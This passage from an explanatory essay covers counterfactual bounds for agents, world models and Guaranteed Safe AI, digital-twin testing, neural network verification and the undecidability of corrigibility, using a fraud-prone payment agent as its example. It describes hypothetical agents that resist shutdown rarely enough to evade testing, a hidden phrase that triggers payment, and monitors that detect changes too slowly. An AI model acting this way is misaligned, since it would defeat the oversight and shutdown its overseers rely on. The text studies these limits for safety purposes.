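When an agent acts many times, counterfactual probabilities have to be bounded at each step. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the bounds have to cover every structural causal model (SCM) that matches the MDP's transition probabilities. One can represent all of these models by letting each value of the hidden noise specify the next state for every combination of state and action. With four states and two actions, there are already 4⁸ = 65,536 such values, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the process.

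Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, found formulas that give the exact bounds without a search through these values. They also add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, counterfactual monotonicity, means that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely under a different action, and that not seeing a possible outcome can't make it more likely. Applied to Oberst and Sontag's example, where the agent reached state 2, the formulas give these ranges for where a′ would have led:

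| Next state | Probability under a′ in general | Counterfactual probability, no assumptions | With stability | With both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.5–1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.5 |

The width of the bounds depends mostly on how random the environment is. In a simulated grid world where moves were fairly reliable, the average width without either assumption was 0.10. In a much noisier version of the same grid, it was 0.65, and the two assumptions reduced it only to 0.55. In a deterministic environment, the width would be zero because each action could have only one result.

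Choosing a single SCM hides this uncertainty. Lally and colleagues compared policies that assume Gumbel-max with policies that prepare for the worst SCM compatible with the probabilities. In the noisy grid, the Gumbel-max policies averaged −230 in their worst case, while the cautious policies averaged −81.

In practice, people usually have to estimate the probabilities as well. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, extend the bounds to cover errors in these estimates. In the more reliable grid, a good policy earns 333 points on average. The researchers took 100 recorded paths of a worse policy and calculated bounds on what the good policy would have earned on each occasion:

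| How the probabilities were obtained | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| Estimated from 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 |

More data brings the bounds closer to those in the last row but can't make them narrower than that. The remaining gap of 138 points comes entirely from not knowing the SCM, even though the average of 333 is known exactly.

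Bounds can still be narrow enough to support a definite conclusion. On one recorded path through a grid, the agent walked into a fire. The researchers found that changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases but never taken it to the goal. Changing two would have taken it to the goal more than 60% of the time. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many actions would have had to change.

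### How the uncertainty reaches the agent's later actions

So far, the company has been able to work out the agent's own behaviour. It can no longer do so once the agent has to respond to something that never happened. Suppose the original agent, after asking, always follows the staff's advice, paying if they approve the request and refusing if they report a fraud. Whether it would have paid the fraudster after asking then depends on what the staff would have said.

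This question is about what the AI would have done, and the company knows exactly how the agent responds to either answer from the staff. But the log doesn't contain the staff's answer, because nobody asked them. If the staff miss four frauds in ten, the agent would have paid with probability 0.4. If they catch every fraud and the other losses come from late fees, it would never have paid. The company's data fit both explanations, so the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

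The uncertainty grows as the exchange continues. A member of staff might approve the request, reject it or tell the agent to check with the supplier, whose reply is also missing from the log. With three possible replies at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible conversations. Running the network on the final step of one conversation takes 0.14 seconds, so the company could do this for all of them in less than two and a half hours. It would then know what the agent would do at the end of each conversation, but not which conversation would have taken place.

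Bounds on single steps also multiply. If we know only that each of five replies had a probability between 0.5 and 1, the probability of the whole sequence could be anywhere from 0.03 to 1. Even with a range of 0.9 to 1 for each reply, ten replies give a range of 0.35 to 1.

Up to the first changed action, the agent receives exactly what it received before. For example, in all five alternative histories that Oberst and Sontag generated for one simulated patient, the vital signs match the record until the new policy chooses a different treatment. Later inputs that the agent's actions couldn't have affected, such as the date or the exchange rate, also match the record. The company needs a model of the environment only for the inputs that the change would have affected.

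### Inputs that would have changed together

The environment can also make the agent's first action uncertain. The question "Would the agent have paid if the amount had been high?" can mean two things. If the company imagines changing only the number on the invoice, the weights and the sampler's draw determine the answer. But the company may be asking what would have happened if the fraudster had decided to ask for more. The fraudster might then also have attached a forged contract or posed as a different supplier, which would have changed the text the network received.

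In the loan example from Strobel and colleagues, the applicant's expenses would have been low if their income had been low. This follows from the SCM equation X₃ = X₁ xor U₃, where X₁ is 1 for high income, X₃ is 1 for high expenses, and U₃ is a hidden noise term that determines whether the two match. The applicant has high income and high expenses, so U₃ must be 0. Their cash flow would still have been negative, because in this SCM it comes from a separate noise term.

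This conclusion depends on the equation, and other equations would fit the same data. Suppose that 80% of people with high incomes have high expenses, compared with 20% of people with low incomes, and that an experiment which changed people's incomes would give the same figures. The table shows three ways in which the hidden noise might work, and what each implies for this applicant:

| How the hidden noise works | Chance of high expenses if the applicant's income had been low |
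|---|---|
| It decides whether expenses match income (the xor equation) | 0% |
| Unrelated influences decide a person's expenses at each level of income | 20% |
| Each person has a fixed tendency to spend, and people with high incomes need less of it to have high expenses | 25% |

Suppose the bank's network rates the low-income applicant as high risk if expenses are high and as low risk if expenses are low. The probability that it would have rated this applicant as high risk is then between 0 and 25%. To narrow that range, the bank would have to learn more about how its applicants spend their money.

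## How well an environment can be modelled

Some environments, such as video games and test sandboxes, are programs, and they are as easy to know as the network itself. Anyone with the code and the stored random seed can rerun them exactly. Nobody can exactly rerun a workplace such as an accounts department, and AI safety researchers disagree about how good a model of one could be.

### Environments that can be replayed

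Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, put an agent and its environment into one structural causal model (SCM). The researchers, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, used small grid worlds in which every random event depends on a single seed, ω:

- world state: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- agent's memory: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
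- action: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

A given ω fully determines the outcome. The simulator can rewind a run to any step, change something and continue along a new branch. The branch shows what would have happened on that occasion if the seed stays the same, whereas a new seed produces a fresh run.

One of their experiments uses two identical rooms, each with a red and a green reward. At the start one of the two gates opens at random, and the run ends when the agent picks up a reward. An unknown agent enters the open room and picks the red one. To find out whether it would have done the same if the other gate had opened, an analyst with access to the agent and the environment could reset the run, open the other gate and watch.

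Déletang and colleagues asked how well an analyst could do without that access. They trained two reference agents, one to collect red rewards and one to collect green, and gave the unknown agent an even chance of being either type. After it picked up one red reward, the probability that it was the red type was 0.996. The probability that it would have picked red in the other room was 0.992, which is 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004, since a red type almost always picks red and a green type almost never does. With a reset, the analyst could have observed the choice instead of estimating it. The estimate depends on the unknown agent being one of the two types, and the researchers say that an analyst can't make meaningful counterfactual claims without a suitable reference group.

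Suppose the company builds a sandbox in which code simulates the senders and the staff. The simulated staff member catches a fraud if a random number is below 0.6. The number stored for the morning of the loss is 0.45, so asking would have prevented the loss. In the real department, the company could only estimate the probability that asking would have prevented it.

A stored seed can still mislead if the program takes all its random numbers from one list. Say the next two numbers are 0.45 and 0.05, and a sender is a fraudster if their number is below 0.1. If the agent pays, the program doesn't generate a reply from the staff, so the next sender gets 0.45 and is genuine. If the agent asks, the staff's reply uses up 0.45, so the next sender gets 0.05 and is a fraudster. In the program, asking about one invoice really does change whether the next sender is a fraudster, but that is no use to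 someone who wants to learn about invoices. Programmers can avoid this problem by giving each variable its own list.

### Websites, markets and people

Déletang and colleagues name two situations in which an analyst can't simulate the counterfactual. Either no realistic simulation exists, as for an agent that acts in the real world, or one exists but the analyst can't use it freely, for example because it belongs to another company. A live website can involve both problems. Its owner might be able to restore yesterday's database but couldn't reproduce how other visitors behaved that day.

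Markets are harder to model. *World Models*, a survey of learned simulators (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), lists three basic obstacles in business and finance: non-stationarity, identifiability and reflexivity. Non-stationarity means that the market's rules change over time, so old data describes a market that no longer exists. Reflexivity means that people in the market respond to predictions and trades, including those of the agent under study.

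Outside markets, people also adapt to AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only until other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Fraudsters could adapt to the original payment agent in the same way. Nine in ten of them now ask for high amounts, although the agent pays 90% of low requests immediately. If they all switched to low amounts, the agent would immediately pay 90 of every hundred frauds, and the staff would miss four of the other ten. The company would lose money on 9.4% of requests instead of 5.6%, with the same weights and the same staff.

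A 2022 forum post, *The limited upside of interpretability*, argues that an advanced AI and its environment may together be computationally irreducible, which means that nobody can predict what the system will do with less work than running it. The post borrows the idea from ecology. An ecologist may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest, but not which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy. It can therefore be possible to answer questions about averages even when single cases are unpredictable. One reader similarly said that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, without running it, but that it is easy to predict that it will win.

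Irreducibility does little harm in a sandbox, where the system is easy to run, but it matters in a live environment, which runs at its own speed and can't be restarted from the same point.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues are the best-known optimists about modelling environments. They propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

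Without a world model, one can only prove statements about a system's outputs. The small payment network without a sampler never pays a high amount at once in any possible world. Proving that it rarely loses the company money requires a model of senders and staff, because losses also depend on what they do.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator comes near the bottom. Above it are causal models that software has learned and people have tested, then causal models that experts have fully checked, and then models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Engineers could combine these kinds, for instance by using a strict model of a car's sensors and a looser one of pedestrians.

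They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They propose a nondeterministic model, which contains a range of ways a person might behave instead of one prediction or one set of probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe under each of them.

For the payment agent, suppose the specification is that the company loses money on at most 6% of requests. Under the precise model, where nine in ten fraudsters ask for high amounts and the staff catch 60% of the frauds they see, the original agent passes with a loss rate of 5.6%. A cautious model might allow for fraudsters asking for any amount and the staff catching anywhere from 50% to 80%. In the worst case, all the fraudsters ask for low amounts and the staff catch half of the frauds they see, so the loss rate is 9.5% and the agent fails. An agent that always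 asks would pass, because its worst case is 5%. The cautious model covers the possibility that fraudsters will change their habits, without assuming that they will.

The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this too. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To be 99% sure over 1,000 steps, the company would need an ε of about one in 100,000. It would also need some way of knowing ε, because the formula does not provide it.

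Some critics say the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every plan for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI might succeed by correcting its course as it goes, which takes much less foresight than a proof in advance. A model inside an AI may also be of no use to people who need to read and check it.

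### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about systems of symbols, and apply to the world only as far as the symbols match it. Engineers who formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars proved that the program would run as designed, but proved nothing about the landing. One analysis attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

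Two more of his objections are about the size of the task. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. The simulation would also need to start from the right initial conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, the data for a whole brain would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise estimates that the biology such proofs would require is something like a thousand years of progress away.

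Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Her main answer is that a safety proof needs a sound model, meaning that everything the model implies is true, but the model doesn't have to be precise. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody knows the temperature. Researchers could show that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in.

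This makes the problem far smaller, though Ammann accepts that the full system she describes is still too hard. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. And a model can be sound about infection but omit other routes to harm. Dickson mentions one, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a human cell.

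Both sides cite the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Dickson draws on Seshia's work with colleagues to describe the many layers of uncertainty between a self-driving car's model and the road. Dalrymple and colleagues take from it the more hopeful idea of specifying safety for the whole system instead of each part. Engineers can specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise one correctly. This helps with the specification, but the verifier still needs a model of where pedestrians might go.

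The main disagreement is whether a range of possible behaviours can be wide enough to be certain to include the true one, yet narrow enough to prove anything. A critic who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted commented on Ammann's post, calling the idea "risible" for non-trivial safety properties and asking for a demonstration. He also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but call for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI when arguing that it is important.

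Ammann had conceded part of this. She thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on individual behaviour, where people's differences don't average out. By that standard, the company might get a useful guarantee about its losses over a year, but it wouldn't get one about what a particular member of staff would have said on a particular morning.

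She also proposes a runtime monitor, which compares events with the world model and hands control to a simpler, safer system if they don't match. The critic thought monitoring was an excellent idea but asked why anyone with a guarantee would need it. They would need it because the guarantee depends on assumptions, which the monitor checks. But the monitor can take time to detect a change. If every fraudster switched to low amounts, the share of low requests would rise from 46% to 55%. By a standard calculation, the company would need about 240 requests for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. By then it would have lost money on about 23 requests, compared with 13 or 14 if nothing had changed. Backup systems work best when they can undo the damage, but money paid to a fraudster usually can't be recovered.

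Dalrymple led a programme to develop these ideas at ARIA, a British government research agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" checking its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA said it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use its mathematical tools and would instead make the tools themselves more powerful (ARIA, 2025). It cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow, and its *Safeguarded AI* page now gives cybersecurity as the main application. ARIA said it made the change because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected, so the change isn't evidence that world models failed. The work is now moving towards software, where even Dickson accepts that formal proofs are useful.

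### Testing a digital twin

One can test a model by comparing it with data. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) works out what such a comparison can establish. A digital twin is a simulation of a real system, such as a patient's body or a factory, that people use to predict the effects of their actions. The paper calls a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting point and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same probabilities as the real ones. A twin can meet this definition without being right about any particular patient.

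Cornish and colleagues show that records of what people did and what happened next can't certify a twin in this sense, however many there are, because hidden factors may have influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. A randomised trial would rule this out. Without one, people have to assume there are no such factors, which Cornish and colleagues consider rarely true of typical data.

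Records can still prove a twin wrong. The method takes a sequence of actions and finds the cases where people followed it. It uses the recorded outcomes for those cases and fills in the lowest possible outcome for all the others, which gives a lower bound on the true average. Filling in the highest possible outcome instead gives an upper bound. A twin whose average falls outside the bounds can't be correct, whatever the hidden factors were.

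Suppose a human clerk handled a thousand payment requests, and nobody recorded the reasons for the clerk's decisions. The clerk asked the staff about 478 of them, and the company lost money on 29 of those. If the clerk had asked about all thousand, the loss rate would have been between 2.9%, with no losses among the other 522, and 55.1%, with a loss on every one. We can therefore reject a twin that predicts 1%, but not one that predicts 20%, even if the true rate is 4%. The range is 52.2 percentage points wide because the clerk did something else on 52.2% of the requests.

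For longer sequences, the range can become too wide to be useful. Cornish and colleagues studied four hours of sepsis treatment with 25 possible dose combinations each hour, which makes 390,625 sequences, and few patients follow any given one. They narrowed the range by also selecting patients according to their condition during treatment. Doctors often treat patients in a similar condition alike, so a larger share of such a group follows the same sequence.

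They used this method to test the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. They used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses, each of which had to be true if Pulse was correct, and tested them on the rest. The procedure kept the chance of even one false rejection below 5%. Pulse failed for ten of the 14 bodily measurements they examined. They rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about blood chloride and 21 of 94 about sodium. Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature, and overestimated sodium and glucose. With the older, wider bounds, they could reject only one of 46 hypotheses about chloride.

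Simply comparing the twin's output with the records would have been misleading. In two groups of patients, simulated glucose levels seemed to match the real ones almost equally well, but the test rejected Pulse for only one group. The test assumes that the records are independent of one another and that conditions won't change when the twin is used. If fraudsters change their habits, for example, last year's result is weak evidence of how accurate the twin is this year.

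The company can do better than a hospital here because it knows its agent's weights. It can compute the probability of each action, correct the ledger, and so confirm a twin's average predictions to within sampling error. For a single case, however, the company's data only restrict the probability that asking would have prevented the loss to between 0.6 and 1. The company could therefore refute a twin that gave 0.3, but it couldn't confirm a twin whose prediction fell within that range.

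### Learned world models

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to simulate environments. Zidan and colleagues define such a world model as one that gives the probabilities of the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. They describe how DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman performance in several difficult domains without being told the rules, using a learned model that predicts only what is needed for planning. Developers can check a model of a game against the game itself as often as they like.

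Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors and the transfer from simulation to reality among persistent problems. Errors compound because the model's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step has a 36% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right.

High accuracy doesn't make a world model safe to use either, as Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works. For example, a model trained on the payment ledger without the amounts would learn that the company loses money on 5.2% of requests when the agent pays at once and 6.1% when it asks. Both figures match the ledger exactly, but an agent that used them to plan would always pay, and the company would lose money on 10% of requests, almost twice the predicted rate.

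Even a perfect world model of this kind would not be enough to answer questions about a single case, because it contains only probabilities. An analyst would still have to add assumptions about the noise.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model and, at the same time, a simplified symbolic version that software can verify, with a measured error between the two. The paper points to early results in which agents used learned models to improve their policies with a safety guarantee, but it presents the full combination of learning and verification as a goal.

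The company could also have a language model play its staff. The company could then replay the simulated conversation exactly, but would learn only what the language model would have said. Suppose the language model catches 90% of frauds and the real staff catch 60%. The simulation would predict losses on 1% of requests if the agent always asked, when the true figure is 4%. The company could find this gap by testing both on the same set of frauds, then adjust the language model until it also caught 60%. The two still might not catch the same frauds. If their successes were unrelated, they would agree on only 52% of cases, so the simulation could predict the year's losses correctly but be little better than a coin toss at predicting whether the staff would have caught the fraud on the morning of the loss.

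### Precise models and cautious ones

The table shows what the company can conclude about two agents as it assumes less about its environment. It leaves late fees aside.

| What the model assumes | Loss rate of original agent | Loss rate if the agent always asks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of requests are frauds, nine in ten of them for high amounts, and staff catch 60% | 5.6% | 4% |
| The same, but fraudsters may ask for any amount | Up to 9.4% | 4% |
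| Staff may also catch anywhere from 50% to 80% | Up to 9.5% | Up to 5% |
| Up to 30% of requests may also be frauds | Up to 28.5% | Up to 15% |
| Any share of frauds and any catch rate | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

With the precise model in the first row, the company would approve the original agent under its 6% limit. When fraudsters changed their habits, it would find out that the model was wrong. With the model in the fourth row, it would have to reject both agents, even if frauds never rose above 10% and always asking would have kept losses at 4%. The last row is certain to be true but doesn't help the company decide anything.

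Wide bounds can still be enough to choose between two options. If a share s of requests are frauds and the staff catch a share c of those they see, the company loses money on s of its requests by always paying and on s(1 − c) by always asking. Asking is therefore at least as good whatever s and c are, so the company doesn't need to estimate them. But this holds only if the model includes every important way of losing money. With 10% frauds and a 60% catch rate, asking would be worse if it led to late fees on more than about 6.7% of genuine requests.

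## Inputs on which the network has never been run

A cautious model of the environment has to allow for many different requests, and the company can't run its agent on all of them. If a request is 1,000 tokens long and the network's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible requests. Even if requests are only five tokens long, there are 10²⁵ of them, and a million chips that each perform 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 200 million years to run a network with 7 billion weights on every one.

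This leads to a strong argument that the remaining uncertainty is computational. The weights determine the network's output for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ requests, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the product of two large numbers that nobody has multiplied. Someone with unlimited computing power could answer any question about the network's behavior across all inputs without learning anything new about the world. Everyone else has the same facts but can't work out all their consequences. Studying its staff and suppliers would not bring the company any closer to the answer.

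### Which inputs will arrive

The argument works for questions about all inputs, but not for every question about what the network will do. If the company had tomorrow's hundred requests today, it could run the network on all of them in 14 seconds. So it has enough computing power to predict tomorrow's outputs, but it doesn't know what people will write, which depends on the environment.

Questions about averages have the same gap, because answering them requires a probability distribution over inputs, which the weights do not provide. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore defines the causal model as the network paired with an input distribution. Its framework excludes systems that have no fixed input distribution.

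The distribution of requests can make an enormous difference, even when the network's response to each possible request stays the same. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent pay anyone immediately, and one genuine request in ten million contains it. In a year with a million genuine requests, the company will probably never see the phrase. But a fraudster who discovers it can put it in every request they send.

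A question about all inputs doesn't require a probability distribution over them, so the company only has to specify which inputs are possible. If it could prove that no possible request makes the agent pay a high amount at once, it wouldn't have to predict what fraudsters will write.

### Checking infinitely many inputs

Verification tools try to prove a statement about every input in some range without running the network on each one. We can do this by hand for the small payment network. Its inputs were 0 or 1, which gave four cases, but here they can take any value from 0 to 1. The first input, x₁, is the company's confidence that it knows the sender, and x₂ is the amount as a share of the maximum allowed. The network still computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and z = 2h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, and the agent pays at once if z is above 0. The company wants to prove that the agent never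 pays at once when the amount is at least half the maximum.

A ReLU neuron is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on, z is a linear function of the inputs, and it is easy to find its highest value. Two neurons give four cases:

| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for z | Highest z if x₂ is at least 0.5 | Highest z if x₂ is at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
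| On | Off | 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Off | On | 0.5 − x₁ − x₂ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Off | Off | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The statement is true because z is never above 0 for amounts of at least half the maximum. It would be false if it covered all amounts of at least 0.4. When the amount is 0.4 and the company is certain that it knows the sender, z is 0.3 and the agent pays. One forward pass is enough to confirm this counterexample.

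Tools rarely go through every case. Most of the leading ones use branch and bound, which starts with rough limits and splits the problem into cases only if those limits don't settle it. When x₂ is at least 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at least 0, so z is at most 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. That limit is above 0, so the tool has to split on h₁. If h₁ is off, z is at most −0.5. If h₁ is on, x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so their sum is at least 1 and the sum inside h₂ can't be negative. The formula in the first row then gives a z of at most 0. This proves the statement with two cases instead of four.

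### Why verification is NP-complete

Each additional neuron can double the number of cases to check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has only five inputs, but its 300 neurons can be on or off in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. When researchers first verified these networks, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. The competition now gives each tool about two minutes per check.

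Better tools help with many networks, but probably no tool can be fast on all of them, because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and solving it means determining whether any choice of values satisfies every condition.

To turn the puzzle into a network, we write true as 1 and false as 0 and use one neuron for each condition. For the condition above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so for each variable x we add two neurons whose difference, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes every condition's neuron and every variable's difference zero.

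A tool that could quickly check any such network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. It could then quickly solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. A forward pass is enough to check a counterexample, so the search for one is also in NP. That makes the search NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every NP-complete problem.

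Kaulen and colleagues use networks of this kind to test the tools themselves. The puzzles have up to 100 variables, enough for about 10³⁰ combinations of values, yet each network has a single hidden layer. The organisers know in advance which puzzles have solutions, so they can tell when a tool is wrong.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many networks are easier. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. But people can make some hidden behaviours infeasible to find, even with all the weights.

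The difficulty of proving a statement about a network also depends on how the network is built, as well as on what it does. Relusplitter, a program in the competition, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but the same statement about it is harder to prove. Two people could therefore have the weights of networks that behave identically, and only one person might be able to prove that the behaviour is safe.

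### What current tools can verify

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the July 2026 competition compared 13 tools on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. It combines branch and bound with a fast method for calculating bounds on GPUs. Two researchers built the second-place tool in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

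The largest network in the competition classifies images and has 138 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as a language model with 7 billion. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The main benchmark for them has two image classifiers, deliberately kept to two or three layers, with 68,000 and 76,000 weights. Another benchmark includes image generators, some of which use transformers, with up to 68 million weights, but only five numbers in the input can vary.

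Most of these problems are about inputs close to a known example. For the two small transformers, the tools must prove that the network still recognises a picture if each of its 3,072 colour values changes by up to 1/255. Even counting only whole steps on the usual colour scale, this allows up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures, and the tools have 100 seconds to cover them all. They can succeed without running the network on each picture, so a huge number of inputs doesn't by itself make verification impossible. But these pictures look almost the same to a person, whereas requests to a payment agent can differ in every word.

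The benchmark closest to such requests uses sentences, such as ones in which a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers rephrased each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. A tool must then prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new way of asking the same question could fall outside the box.

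Rounding is another difficulty, because proofs often treat numbers as exact. In the payment example, the highest z is exactly 0, so a tiny upward error could make the agent pay. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for counterexamples. A counterexample counts as fully correct only if the organisers run the network and find that it meets the stated conditions exactly. Those that miss the output conditions by up to 0.0001 go into a separate category. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result can still depend on the software when an output is very close to the boundary.

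The company can't expect these tools to produce a proof for a full-sized language model that reads a 1,000-token request. The company may never find out whether a bad request exists, even though the weights determine the answer.

### Agents that run without limit

The cases so far involve a network that computes one output and stops. An agent that keeps notes and acts repeatedly can run forever. If its memory is also unlimited, some questions about it are undecidable, which means that no program can answer them correctly in every case, however much computing power it has.

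One such question is whether an agent is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a definition from 2015 with five requirements:

- The agent shuts down when asked.
- It does not stop people from pressing its off switch.
- It does not try to have the switch pressed.
- Any agents it creates also accept shutdown.
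- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Whether an agent will always comply with requests to shut down depends on its behavior on every possible input. It may obey a thousand such requests and resist the next because something in the situation differs from anything people have tried.

Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these corrigibility requirements. For any computer program, we can build an agent that only runs the program and, if it finishes, takes a forbidden action. A general test for corrigibility would determine whether the agent ever takes that action, and so whether the program ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can determine whether programs finish.

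Knowing the weights doesn't help here, because the proof already assumes that the tester has a complete description of the agent and its environment. Each step may be easy to compute, but there is no last step after which the tester can stop waiting. But the proof doesn't rule out guarantees for particular agents, and engineers could design an agent so that its corrigibility is easier to prove.

If the number of steps is limited and each step has finitely many possible inputs, the question is decidable, because one could in principle check every history. But there may be far too many histories to check in practice. If the agent reads a 1,000-token message at each of ten steps, and each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of messages.

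Nayebi calls limited horizons a "decidable island" and argues that a verifier can efficiently check a given agent in a given environment with a randomised method. This result counts an agent as safe only if the probability of a violation is exactly zero, which random tests can't establish in general. For example, an agent might choose random values for the variables in a 3-SAT puzzle and resist shutdown only if they solve it. If the puzzle has 100 variables and one solution, the agent resists about once in 10³⁰ runs. A method that always distinguished this agent from a safe one would also solve 3-SAT. Efficient testing is realistic only for violations that are reasonably common.

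Some tools verify a network together with a mathematical model of its surroundings over a limited period. Ladner and colleagues describe one, CORA, that can check whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over a given period.

### Designing an agent to be corrigible

Nayebi also proposes a design that should make corrigibility easier to guarantee. The agent has five separate scores, in strict order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and success at its task. In practice, the agent would have to learn these scores, so they would contain errors. For a single decision, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most:

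C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_ctrl measures how far the agent falls short of the best available plan, and ε_model is the largest error in its combined score over all possible histories. Larger gaps between the priorities make C smaller. If planning is perfect (ε_ctrl = 0), C = 3 and ε_model = 0.01, the probability is at most 12%.

The formula replaces one question about all inputs with another. To use it, someone has to know the largest error that a learned score makes on any history, but testing the score on a sample shows only its errors on that sample.

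The version for agents that act repeatedly is much more restrictive. It requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain later. Given the other conditions, this is possible only if delaying a reward by one step reduces its value to the agent to less than a ninth. Even if the delay reduces it to a tenth, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about a billion times higher for ten steps than for one. Such a bound would be useful only if the errors were extremely small.

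### How much a million clean tests show

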